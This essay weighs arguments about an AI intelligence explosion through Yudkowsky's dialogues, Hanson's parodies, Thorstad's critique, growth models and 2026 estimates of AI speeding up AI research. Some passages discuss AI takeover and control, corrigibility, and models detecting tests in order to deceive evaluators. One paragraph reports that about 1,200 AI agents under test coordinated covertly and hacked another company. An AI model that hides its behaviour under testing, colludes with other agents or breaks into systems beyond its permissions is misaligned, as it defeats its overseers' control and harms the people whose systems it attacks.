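The Believer wins the argument without forecasting well. The Believer boldly predicts that a billion years from now, brains may be able to design a thousand-part machine in as little as a decade. Yudkowsky's joke is that even the enthusiast is far too timid, but it also means that the dialogue contains no method for getting the numbers right. When the Skeptic asks what makes brains so fast, the Believer can only mumble about "abstraction", and the Skeptic asks whether you get it from a potion or an amulet. The Believer happens to be right, but an inventor with a perpetual-motion machine would give an equally vague explanation.

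### Possible is not the same as probable

Readers of *Surprised by Brains* saw its main limitation immediately. One asked how it was not a surface analogy, and Yudkowsky answered that it was one, and that the debate would have just ended if it proved anything. Another reader called it a brilliant parable about possibility that had no bearing on probability. Yudkowsky later said that the arrival of AI won't be like the arrival of humans, and that he chooses his analogies using knowledge that the analogies don't contain. He meant *Surprised by Brains* mainly to counter absurdity bias, the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds ridiculous.

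The dialogue shows that sounding absurd is a poor reason to reject a forecast, because an observer who used that test would have rejected both squirrels and cities. But many absurd-sounding forecasts are also wrong, so a reader who overcomes the bias against them still needs evidence. One commenter imagined two worms debating whether intelligent beings would compete with them for dead leaves. The worried worm and the hopeful worm both sound silly, so the technique can embarrass believers in dangerous AI as easily as it embarrasses skeptics.

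Another reader noticed how much the Believer benefits from when the dialogue is set. By Hanson's dates, animal brains are about 600 million years old. If a Believer had announced every million years that brains were about to start designing machines, the Skeptic would have won nearly 600 debates before losing one. The result would also change if the dialogue were about ants, which have lived in large cooperative colonies for tens of millions of years. A Believer impressed by the early colonies could have made many of the same arguments, and the Skeptic would have been right about the lack of precedent, the diminishing returns and the missing tools.

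Yudkowsky already knew how things had turned out for humans, so he was certain to find a case where the doubters were wrong. A dialogue written that way can refute the claim that AI *cannot* transform the world, but it is a very weak argument against the claim that AI probably won't.

Hanson replied that species can't easily exchange genes, so when early humans happened to evolve better brains, chimpanzees had no way to acquire them, and the improvement spread only as humans did. Among humans, ideas leak to anyone who can imitate or listen, as happened with farming. Hanson asked what would stop future innovations from leaking too.

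Yudkowsky found the answer obvious. He said AIs would improve mainly by rewriting their equivalent of a brain, while humans can't replace their cortex with a better one. Hanson said this was the key point he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue, and asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon reach the other AIs.

They seem to be answering different questions. Copying software is far easier than moving genes between species, so Hanson has the better case about rivalry between AIs, if their owners can't keep secrets. But leaks between AIs would not do much to help humans keep up, just as humans copying one another freely did not help chimpanzees keep up with humans.

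### Two machines argue about humans

Yudkowsky returned to the method in 2025 with *On Fleshling Safety*, a dialogue of about 23,000 words that he says is best considered nonfiction in a fictional frame. In it, a machine named Trapaucius once seeded a lifeless planet with a simple replicator. When he visited 20,000 years ago, he found creatures chipping stone axes and shooting arrows. His friend Klurl, also a machine, is alarmed and wants to go there at once with the ship's shields up. On the way they argue about whether these "fleshlings" could be dangerous.

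Trapaucius thinks he can prove that fleshlings will never have nuclear weapons, because enriching uranium requires spinning centrifuges and no fleshling's body produces enough energy to crank one. Klurl replies that they could find another source of power. Trapaucius says that no fleshling lives long enough to learn everything the job requires, and Klurl suggests that many of them might each learn a part. Trapaucius has also found in experiments that fleshlings can't multiply 64-bit numbers (up to 20 digits long), even after a lifetime of examples. Klurl knows of no step in building a bomb that requires doing this without external aids. Someone who lists simple things that chatbots get wrong and concludes that chatbots can't be dangerous is reasoning as Trapaucius does.

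In a subtler exchange, Trapaucius reveals that fleshling brains run ten million times slower than machine minds, so 20,000 years gives them very little time to think. This shakes Klurl until he realizes that the correction also applies to the past. If fleshlings think that slowly, they got from fire to bows and arrows with much less thought than he had supposed, which makes them more impressive.

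When the ship arrives, the planet has thousands of nuclear missiles. Trapaucius observes that none of them can take the ship by surprise and says that events have proved him right.

The longer argument is about obedience. Machine parents build their children to accept correction, a trait Yudkowsky calls "korrigibility", after AI researchers' term "corrigibility" for a system's willingness to let people correct it. Trapaucius has seen young fleshlings learn from their parents and usually obey them. He concludes that fleshlings are korrigible, with some errors, and will hand over their precious metals once he explains that he is their creator. Klurl thinks the same behaviour could come from something else, perhaps a mixture of love, imitation and respect, which might not extend to a stranger in a spaceship. Trapaucius replies that his theory is simpler. Klurl answers that it seems simple only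 to a machine, which already has a word for korrigibility and the code for it.

To show how unreliable intuition can be here, Klurl asks how foxes that eat too many rabbits would evolve. Trapaucius supposes they would learn to restrain themselves. But a fox that holds back leaves fewer descendants than one that doesn't, so restraint seldom spreads. Klurl adds that when experimenters selected whole populations for slow growth, some individuals began eating the young of others.

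He also illustrates the disagreement with numbers. Suppose evolution favours korrigibility by ten to one over any single alternative that explains the same behaviour. With a thousand such alternatives, the chance of korrigibility is 10 in 1,010, or about 1%. If there are only ten alternatives, and evolution favours korrigibility over the best of them by a trillion to one, korrigibility is practically certain. Trapaucius keeps naming pressures that favour obedience, but he never shows that they are strong enough to outweigh all the alternatives together.

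The two then abduct a woman named Karissa Sivar and try to build a lie detector by ordering her to give right and wrong answers to sums. She guesses their plan and makes herself visibly tense whenever they tell her to answer wrongly, hoping they will miss the subtler signs when she deceives them for real. People who test AI models have a similar problem if a model can tell it is being tested.

The ending supports Trapaucius's argument more than one might expect. After seeing what machine intelligence can do, humans race to build their own. Just before one of their AIs becomes superintelligent, a device that Trapaucius unknowingly buried billions of years earlier scours the planet. A hidden safeguard had been protecting machine civilization all along. One reader remarked that Trapaucius's faith in the galaxy's record of safety was therefore a valid argument, because the record had a systematic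 cause. A long run of safety can be good evidence even when nobody knows what produced it, but only while the cause keeps working.

### Whether the method disproves too much

One reader complained that the method "disproves too much". In that reader's description, a writer finds a rule of thumb that goes against their view and a known exception to it, has one character apply the rule to the exception and another scoff, and then reveals what really happened. Most rules of thumb have exceptions, so the method works against good rules as well as bad ones.

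The same reader wrote a parody in which two characters discuss whether a random device will display 8,888,888,888 next. One says it won't and gives increasingly silly reasons, which the other dismisses. The device then displays that number, and the second character looks wise, even though it was sensible to expect a different one.

Another reader defended Yudkowsky, saying that in most of his arguments Klurl only accuses Trapaucius of overconfidence. Trapaucius had ruled out nuclear weapons and Klurl had said he couldn't, so a real exception is enough to settle the dispute. The defender also thought real examples were fairer than invented ones, because nobody can doubt that they are possible. The critic still objected that Klurl's supposedly hypothetical examples keep coming true, and that readers who already know how humans turned out will think his reasoning is more precise than it is.

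The defence works for the argument about weapons, where Trapaucius claims impossibility and a single missile is enough to prove him wrong. It works less well for the argument about obedience, because Klurl himself claims there that korrigibility is *unlikely*. How unlikely it is depends on how many alternatives there were and how strongly evolution favoured each one, and we can't work out either from the one way humans turned out. A third reader added that if the possibilities were as wide open as Klurl says, he should not have been able to guess human motives so closely.

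### An argument that Trapaucius never makes

Trapaucius thinks that obeying one's creator is natural for any mind. As one reader pointed out, people who trust current models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 make a different argument. They argue that the model had already learned the idea of following instructions from its training text, that Anthropic's further training successfully directed it toward that idea, and that the result carries over to new situations well enough for their purposes. Trapaucius drilled fleshlings in multiplication but never trained them to obey. He left their motives to natural selection, so refuting him does not refute people who rely on training.

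The same reader discussed an exchange in which Trapaucius protests that, by Klurl's logic, the planets could be following some rule other than gravity and ought to fly off into space. Klurl replies that the planets follow an exact rule, which fleshlings don't. But Newton's theory of gravity is slightly wrong, and it was still good enough for landing on the moon. An AI model that is only approximately obedient might be good enough too, depending on how far its situation differs from the ones it was trained and tested in.

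Yudkowsky said in the comments that the people who still needed the story were those who say that training gives an AI a reason to have the motives they want, and that it doesn't select motives at random. Trapaucius says something like this about natural selection. Klurl's thousand alternatives are a fair reply, since a process can be far from random and still miss the result you hoped for.

The people who trust current models claim, more specifically, that this kind of training favours instruction-following by a wide margin. In Klurl's terms, they think the odds are closer to a trillion to one than to ten to one. Researchers can investigate this by varying how they train models and watching what the models do in unfamiliar situations, but they also need to be able to tell whether a model is treating the test the way Karissa Sivar treated hers.

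## Running the self-improvement argument on cities, firms and tools

Yudkowsky's dialogues make fun of people who doubt that AI could change the world quickly, and Hanson has parodied the people who expect it to by applying their argument for a fast takeoff to things like cities, tools and self-help. None of these is an earlier transition like farming, but the test works the same way because we already know, for example, that nobody has taken over the world through self-help.

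### A grand theory of cities

Hanson (2010), in *Is The City-ularity Near?*, begins with an estimate that the land around New York, not counting buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. The title plays on "singularity", an old name for runaway growth in machine intelligence. His mock argument runs as follows:

1. The land is valuable because of how the city is organized. Another fifty-mile square would be worth trillions too if people expected equally useful neighbours there.
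2. That organization dates largely from the age of horses and typewriters, and nobody understands it deeply, so it leaves a lot of room for improvement.
3. Some very clever people discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a far better one.
4. Each improvement makes the city more attractive, which raises the gains from further improvements.
5. The designers earn trillions, spend the money on better theories and then on a war machine, and enslave everyone else.

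So nothing matters more than making sure that the friendly side finds the theory first.

Hanson rejects the third step. He thinks cities work well because people got many details right, and that minds also depend on getting many details right. Since the third step is false of cities, the parody can't show true premises leading to a false conclusion. It can still expose a hidden premise in the target argument, that there is a compact theory of intelligence to be found. People who relied on that premise in 2010 had little evidence for it.

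The fourth step is closer to the truth. Cities do attract people who make them more attractive, and one of Hanson's readers said that much of the urban writer Jane Jacobs's work is about something like a "city-ularity". Yet no city has grown explosively in the way the parody describes. Rome conquered most of the world it knew, but it did so by military force over centuries. Anyone who expects AI to improve explosively because each improvement helps produce the next has to explain why this feedback would be stronger than it is in cities.

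### Replacing "intelligence" with "betterness"

In Hanson's parody *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), collected online in *Our Future*, someone discovers the basics of a theory of betterness. He uses it to improve his health, wealth and work habits, and to improve the theory. After several rounds he is so much better at business, elections or war that he rules the world. It would therefore be very important that the first person to find the theory be nice.

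Hanson complains that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. He thinks an intelligent thing has many separate useful abilities, so no single change can improve them all. He allows an exception for removing a handicap that affects every ability, as when a drugged person sobers up.

Language models have weakened this claim. Developers have repeatedly improved coding, mathematics and translation together by training one model on more data with more computing power. Still, a theory that helps with everything is rare, and the parody is right that having a single word for many abilities is no reason to expect such a theory.

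The classic statement of the takeoff argument is somewhat stronger than the parody suggests, because it names the ability that is supposed to feed back into itself. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, so this machine could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But he gives no reason to think that each new machine would find the next improvement fast enough to cause one.

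### Engelbart's tools for making tools

In the 2008 debate, Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors considering a company called UberTool. The company planned to build tools that would help it build better tools, keeping the main improvements to itself until it could emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince them that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

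He then offered a real candidate, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had a strategy he called bootstrapping, in which the team would use its own tools to develop the next ones. Many of the team's ideas eventually came into wide use, but his laboratory never came close to taking over the world.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was "insufficiently recursive". A mouse may save a designer some time, but most inventing happens in the designer's brain, which the mouse doesn't change. If a tool makes a tenth of a job instantaneous and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job gets only about 11% faster.

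Tools have always helped people make better tools, and better chips now run the software that engineers use to design chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if "self-improvement" means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. An argument that predicts an explosion from self-improvement in this loose sense alone has already failed many times.

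### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

Simple arithmetic shows what a better argument would need. Suppose that each doubling of the total research done on a technology doubles its ability *r* times. Suppose also that the technology does the research itself, so doubling its ability doubles the research done each month.

If *r* is 2, total research has to grow by a factor of 1.41 for ability to double, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the technology now does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 0.71 times as long (1.41 ÷ 2). If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, and therefore twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>(1−r)/r</sup> times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

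| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 19 days | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |

In every row, each doubling takes more research than the one before. Growth accelerates only if the ability to do research rises faster than the amount needed, which happens when *r* is above 1. If researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice the effort gives less than twice the progress, growth speeds up or slows down less from one doubling to the next, but the threshold for acceleration is still 1.

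The second assumption matters just as much. Suppose that doubling the technology's ability raises the monthly amount of research by only 10%, because people still do most of it. Then even with an *r* of 2, each doubling takes about 1.29 times as long as the last, so growth slows. Engelbart's tools probably supplied so little of the research that they could have had excellent returns to research without improving explosively.

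### Whether a better city or firm redesigns itself

The city parody lacks the mechanism that a careful takeoff argument relies on, because a city that becomes twice as productive doesn't give its planners twice the brainpower. It may be able to hire more planners, but they think at the same speed and still have to wait for builders, leases and sewers. They also can't copy the city's most useful residents, or try a thousand street plans overnight and keep the best.

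Firms come closer, because a successful firm can spend its profits on research and better management. But it has to hire and train each new person, and it can't copy its best engineer or directly modify the people it already has.

AI software can be copied and edited. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, if they cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies currently employ thousands. The software these systems write could also be used in their next version almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

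Firms also appear in a separate argument about control. Hanson wrote in 2017 that most firms, cities and nations are more powerful and smarter than most individuals, yet remain largely under control and have not destroyed the world. Law, competition, social norms and politics provide most of that control, and outsiders rarely need to understand an organization's motives in detail.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, develops a similar comparison into a full parallel argument about corporations. She tests the argument that superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, that those goals will probably be bad for humans, and that such systems would end up controlling the future. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. Grace grants that the parallel argument identifies real problems with corporations,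 but people don't generally expect corporations to end the world. She expects defenders to reply that corporations are made of humans, aren't smart enough, or don't pursue their goals consistently enough, and she answers that any such difference should then be part of the argument about AI.

That demand is fair, and defenders can meet part of it. A firm can't do much without its employees, who can refuse an order, leak it to a newspaper or quit. Firms have also escaped control more often than the comparison implies. For example, the East India Company ruled much of India with its own army before the British government took over in 1858. But the parallel still refutes the claim that anything smarter than a person must escape human control.

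It can't show that takeoff won't happen, though, and Hanson doesn't use it that way. He accepts that law, norms and politics might fail against a system that had quickly become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. His confidence in them depends on separate reasons for thinking such a system is unlikely. He also thought that outsiders needn't pay much attention to how others manage their organizations. That became harder to accept in the summer of 2026, when, as Chan and colleagues recount, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

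### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the takeoff argument without a parody. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave humans as far behind as humans have left mice.

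He compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The easy fish go first, and the later ones take hours or weeks to catch. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. His example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling every two years of the number of transistors on a chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry kept it going only by using more labour and capital, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help much, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

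The chip figures help his case less than they seem to. Chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. If research became eighteen times less productive while the pace held steady, research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. That makes *r* roughly 5. If chips had done all the research on chips, and the amount they did had grown in proportion to their power, these diminishing returns would not have stopped progress from accelerating. Progress didn't accelerate because humans did most of the research.

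The estimates for AI software are lower. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a figure of about 1.25 from earlier work on areas such as computer vision and computer chess. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

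These numbers come from limited data, and 1.2 is only slightly above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that the returns might be high enough for runaway growth but that the evidence isn't conclusive. The estimates already account for good ideas running out, so Thorstad's general point about this doesn't refute the takeoff argument. The disagreement is over whether *r* is above 1 and how long it would stay there.

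He has a better case about how long self-improvement could keep accelerating. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous model published in 1960 had it reaching infinity in 2026, yet the world still has fewer than nine billion people. Measurements of *r* also come from past research, and further improvements may get harder to find at an increasing rate. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple example of a ceiling. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double that efficiency.

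Thorstad's other main objection is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. Chan and colleagues consider several possible bottlenecks in AI research. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which would rule out the 16-day doublings in the table unless developers find ways round it, such as improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. Experiments also need computing power, and nobody knows whether they need proportionally more as models grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion.

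However, even a tenfold limit would allow a great deal of change. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is strongest against predictions of machines many orders of magnitude smarter than people, but humans might lose control of machines much less capable than that.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

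In 2022 Thorstad could reasonably ask for better evidence that the self-improvement loop existed, but there is much more evidence now. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that the gain had been about 9% per point since AI coding agents appeared. This was too low, but they thought it was rising.

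Seven weeks later, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data that outsiders normally can't see. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster pace, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

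The estimate of "twice" is imprecise. It runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

To double the overall pace of progress, researchers must speed up by much more than double, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power, so if only the methods are speeding up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speedup must be the square of the methods' speedup, or about four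 to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her guess to around ten times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put it at about twelve.

Thorstad could quote the same calculation, because it means that making researchers ten times faster has only doubled the pace. Believers in takeoff can reply that the boost came from the software and is still growing. Neither observation gives us *r*. The METR result is evidence that AI now supplies a substantial part of the research effort, which Engelbart's mouse never did. It doesn't tell us whether each gain is large enough to produce the next one at the same speed or faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

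Of the forecasters, the AI Futures Project reacted most strongly. In August 2026 it had said its forecasts were only slightly shorter than before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. They now all expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones. They see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

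Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. That is a reason to take the speedup seriously, but also not to rely heavily on the model. The new forecast doesn't depend entirely on the model, though. A straight-line projection of the recent trend, with no further acceleration, also has AI reaching that point by the end of 2027.

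### Which takeoff arguments the parodies refute

The parodies refute arguments that predict an intelligence explosion from wording alone. Someone might argue that intelligence is powerful, that an intelligent machine could make itself more intelligent, and that it would therefore soon rule the world. The argument is just as good if "betterness" replaces "intelligence". The examples of the city and Engelbart's laboratory similarly refute the claim that any technology which helps improve itself will lead to runaway improvement.

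These objections don't apply to a takeoff argument that specifies the loop, with AI doing most AI research and *r* staying above 1. Such an argument doesn't need a grand theory of intelligence. Even if Hanson is right that minds improve through thousands of small gains, a large workforce of fast researchers could find them quickly. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing, because only the ability to do AI research has to grow.

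Part of Hanson's complaint still applies to abilities other than improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate while progress in the broad ones did not, for example if data about the wider world remained scarce. An AI that became very good at making software efficient might be no better at winning elections.

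The claim that a single project will end up ahead of everyone else is harder to defend. In a 2014 post, Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal, and who might have pictured a blacksmith forging one by himself. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson asks why one small project should improve its software so much faster than the rest of the world, when everyone else is trying too and the same feedback helps them.

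The companies now automating their own research are large. Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies are together deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Rivals can still copy much of what a leader does, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Hanson's question is then whether the followers would speed up as well.

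## What past growth rates can and cannot test

The estimates of *r* for AI research rest on a few decades of data. Economic history goes back much further, and people who disagree about AI all appeal to it. Some argue that growth has been steady for two centuries and will stay that way. Hanson, who doubts that one project could capture most of the gains from AI, argues that the economy has sped up enormously before and will probably do so again.

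### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes history as a series of long periods, or modes. Within each mode, world output doubles at a regular interval.

Nobody recorded world output in the Stone Age, so Hanson started from a series that the economist Brad De Long had built from population estimates. De Long assumed that for most of history people consumed little more than they needed to survive, which makes output roughly proportional to population. The population figures are rough too, though Open Philanthropy notes that ancient China and Rome held censuses. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC, leaving 54 data points.

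He then looked for a few steadily doubling quantities that would together reproduce the curve. His preferred version has three, plus settings that control how sudden each changeover is. He also lists the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison, though brain size isn't a measure of output.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part | Speed compared with the mode before |
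|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these same three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before. He admits that this sounds fantastic, but applies his own substitution test and argues that similar predictions before the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic.

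Hanson's forecast depends heavily on how he counts the modes. A simpler version adds four modes together and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the three-mode version. It splits the rise of industry into two smaller jumps, and if the next jump resembles one of those, output would double every year or every four years. Hanson prefers the three-mode version, partly because he can't find a natural meaning for the extra mode. His published range has also changed. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In his abstract for a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote of days, and said that the history only "weakly suggests" this.

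The 6.3-year figure also needs care because no one has observed it. World output was doubling about every fifteen years when Hanson wrote, which his model explains by placing us in the middle of a slow changeover. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* uses the observed fifteen years instead, which makes industry only about sixty times faster than farming. Another sixtyfold jump would mean a doubling every three months.

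Hanson checked his method by ignoring data from after 1900 and predicting growth in the twentieth century. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the changeover to industry too late, although it got nearly the same final doubling time. He concluded that the method is worse at dates than at growth rates.

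The three-mode version has since had a second test and didn't do well. Its settings imply that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it doubled, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Different ways of counting new kinds of goods may explain some of the gap, but the acceleration the model predicted by 2020 didn't happen.

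### "Growth has been steady, so it will stay steady"

The usual argument against a leap in growth starts from the fact that output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Population growth is slowing, and fast growers such as Japan slowed down once they had caught up. Based on a close look at present conditions, Roodman therefore calls it reasonable to expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less.

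By Hanson's figures, the human economy was doubling every 224,000 years just before farming began. A forager who extrapolated that rate would have expected the economy to grow by less than 2% over the next 5,000 years. At the farming rate, it grew about 45-fold in that time. An observer in 1700 who extrapolated the farming rate would have expected growth of about 26% by 2000 and failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

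The conclusion was false both times, but the premise of steady growth is less certain than it looks. Hanson's two oldest population figures alone imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years, so steady growth in the hunting era is closer to an assumption than an observation. By 1700 growth may already have been speeding up. Hanson says output was doubling about once a century by 1750, and Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, dates an increase in productivity gains to around 1650. Someone in 1700 with modern statistics might have had an early warning, but people at the time didn't have them and would have found the steady-growth argument very convincing.

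These failures refute the claim that steady growth must continue. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that it will probably continue for the next few decades, because that prediction, like the Skeptic's doubts about brains, would have been right nearly every time.

Hanson has a good reply, which is to count in doublings of output instead of years. Hunting lasted about nine doublings and farming about eight, while industry has already produced more than nine. By that measure, the steady-growth argument has failed roughly once every eight or nine doublings, and another failure is due. He counts this way because a new mode of growth may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or may be more likely to arise in a bigger economy. If he is right, a century of modern growth contains far more opportunities for a new mode to begin than a century of foraging did. But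 the pattern he relies on rests on only two completed modes of economic growth.

Nobody knows why growth in rich countries has been so steady. Roodman points out that standard growth theory produces a constant rate only if the economist assumes one. Population growth is the most natural candidate for a cause, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while economic growth stayed steady. Without knowing the cause, nobody can say whether AI would disturb the trend, so relying on it is risky.

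### "This invention will multiply growth"

The opposite argument has a poor record as well. American output per person grew at roughly the same pace through the spread of railways, electricity and computers, even though electricity and computers transformed industry. An observer who reasoned in 1900 that electricity would transform every industry and so multiply the growth rate would have been wrong about growth, as would one who said the same about computers in 1970. In the 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Hanson wrote that no more than three bursts of mutually improving tools in human history have substantially changed world growth rates.

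*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates that annual world growth rose from 0.54% to 1.20% with the industrial revolution of 1870 to 1914, which included electricity, and then to 2.50% with the digital one after 1970. Part of that must be due to poorer countries catching up, and world output was already growing fast in the 1950s and 1960s, before most firms had computers. Still, a prediction in 1870 that new technology would double world growth is defensible, while a prediction of a hundredfold increase is not. An argument that an invention will "multiply" growth can't be tested until its author says by how much.

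Hanson explains why most of these predictions fail. Parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but they nearly always slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them. A fast-growing part very rarely transforms the rest of the economy and raises its growth rate to match. The number of scientific journals was doubling every fifteen years from about 1750, when the economy took a century to double, and he suspects that this was an early sign of the industrial mode. Computer hardware later doubled every year or two for decades without the economy speeding up in a similar way. At the time, it would have been hard to tell which of the two would precede faster growth across the economy.

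AI might differ from electricity in how much human work it replaces. Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) argues that a technology can switch the economy to fast growth only if it greatly raises the return on investment. Electric motors, computers and Engelbart's mouse left people to do most of the remaining work, whereas a machine that could do nearly all jobs would not. The failed predictions are therefore a fair test of the claim that AI that handles some tasks well will bring explosive growth, but a poor test of the claim that full automation would.

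Hanson himself is impatient with predictions of imminent automation. In a 2023 essay he wrote that alarm about machines taking all the jobs has returned about every three decades since at least the 1930s, and that the alarmists were wrong each time. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to that essay, rejects these cases as evidence because those machines were well below human level, while the worry is about machines near or above it. That is a fair distinction, but it also means the earlier episodes can't support the worry.

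### Other curves through the same history

Roodman fits a different kind of curve, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. More people produce more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at once, so growth leads to faster growth. *Does economic history point toward a singularity* describes a strong form of this hypothesis, in which the growth rate was roughly proportional to output for most of history, up to the twentieth century. Roodman estimates a weaker effect, with each doubling of output raising the growth rate by about 46%.

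On this view farming and industry need no special explanation. When Roodman draws the curve on suitable scales, the two revolutions appear as small deviations from a nearly straight line. Random shocks push the economy above or below its expected path, and most historical observations fall near the middle of the model's predicted range. The model's forecast is a problem, because the curve reaches infinite output in a finite time, with 2047 as the median year and a chance of about one in 10<sup>69</sup> that it never does.

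Earlier curves of this type had the same problem. One that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004, and the 1960 population model did so on Friday, November 13, 2026. Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite, since that would violate the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

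Philippon finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% by the time it reaches 200. The yearly gain has increased only a few times, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) add in *Is Growth Additive?* that professional forecasts of productivity fit this pattern better than the exponential one.

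| Account of the past | What happens if the pattern continues |
|---|---|
| Hanson: long steady modes, each over a hundred times faster than the last | A new mode in which output doubles every few weeks |
| Roodman: growth speeds up as output rises | Output heads for infinity around 2047 |
| Philippon: productivity gains of constant size, with rare increases | Productivity keeps rising, by a shrinking percentage |

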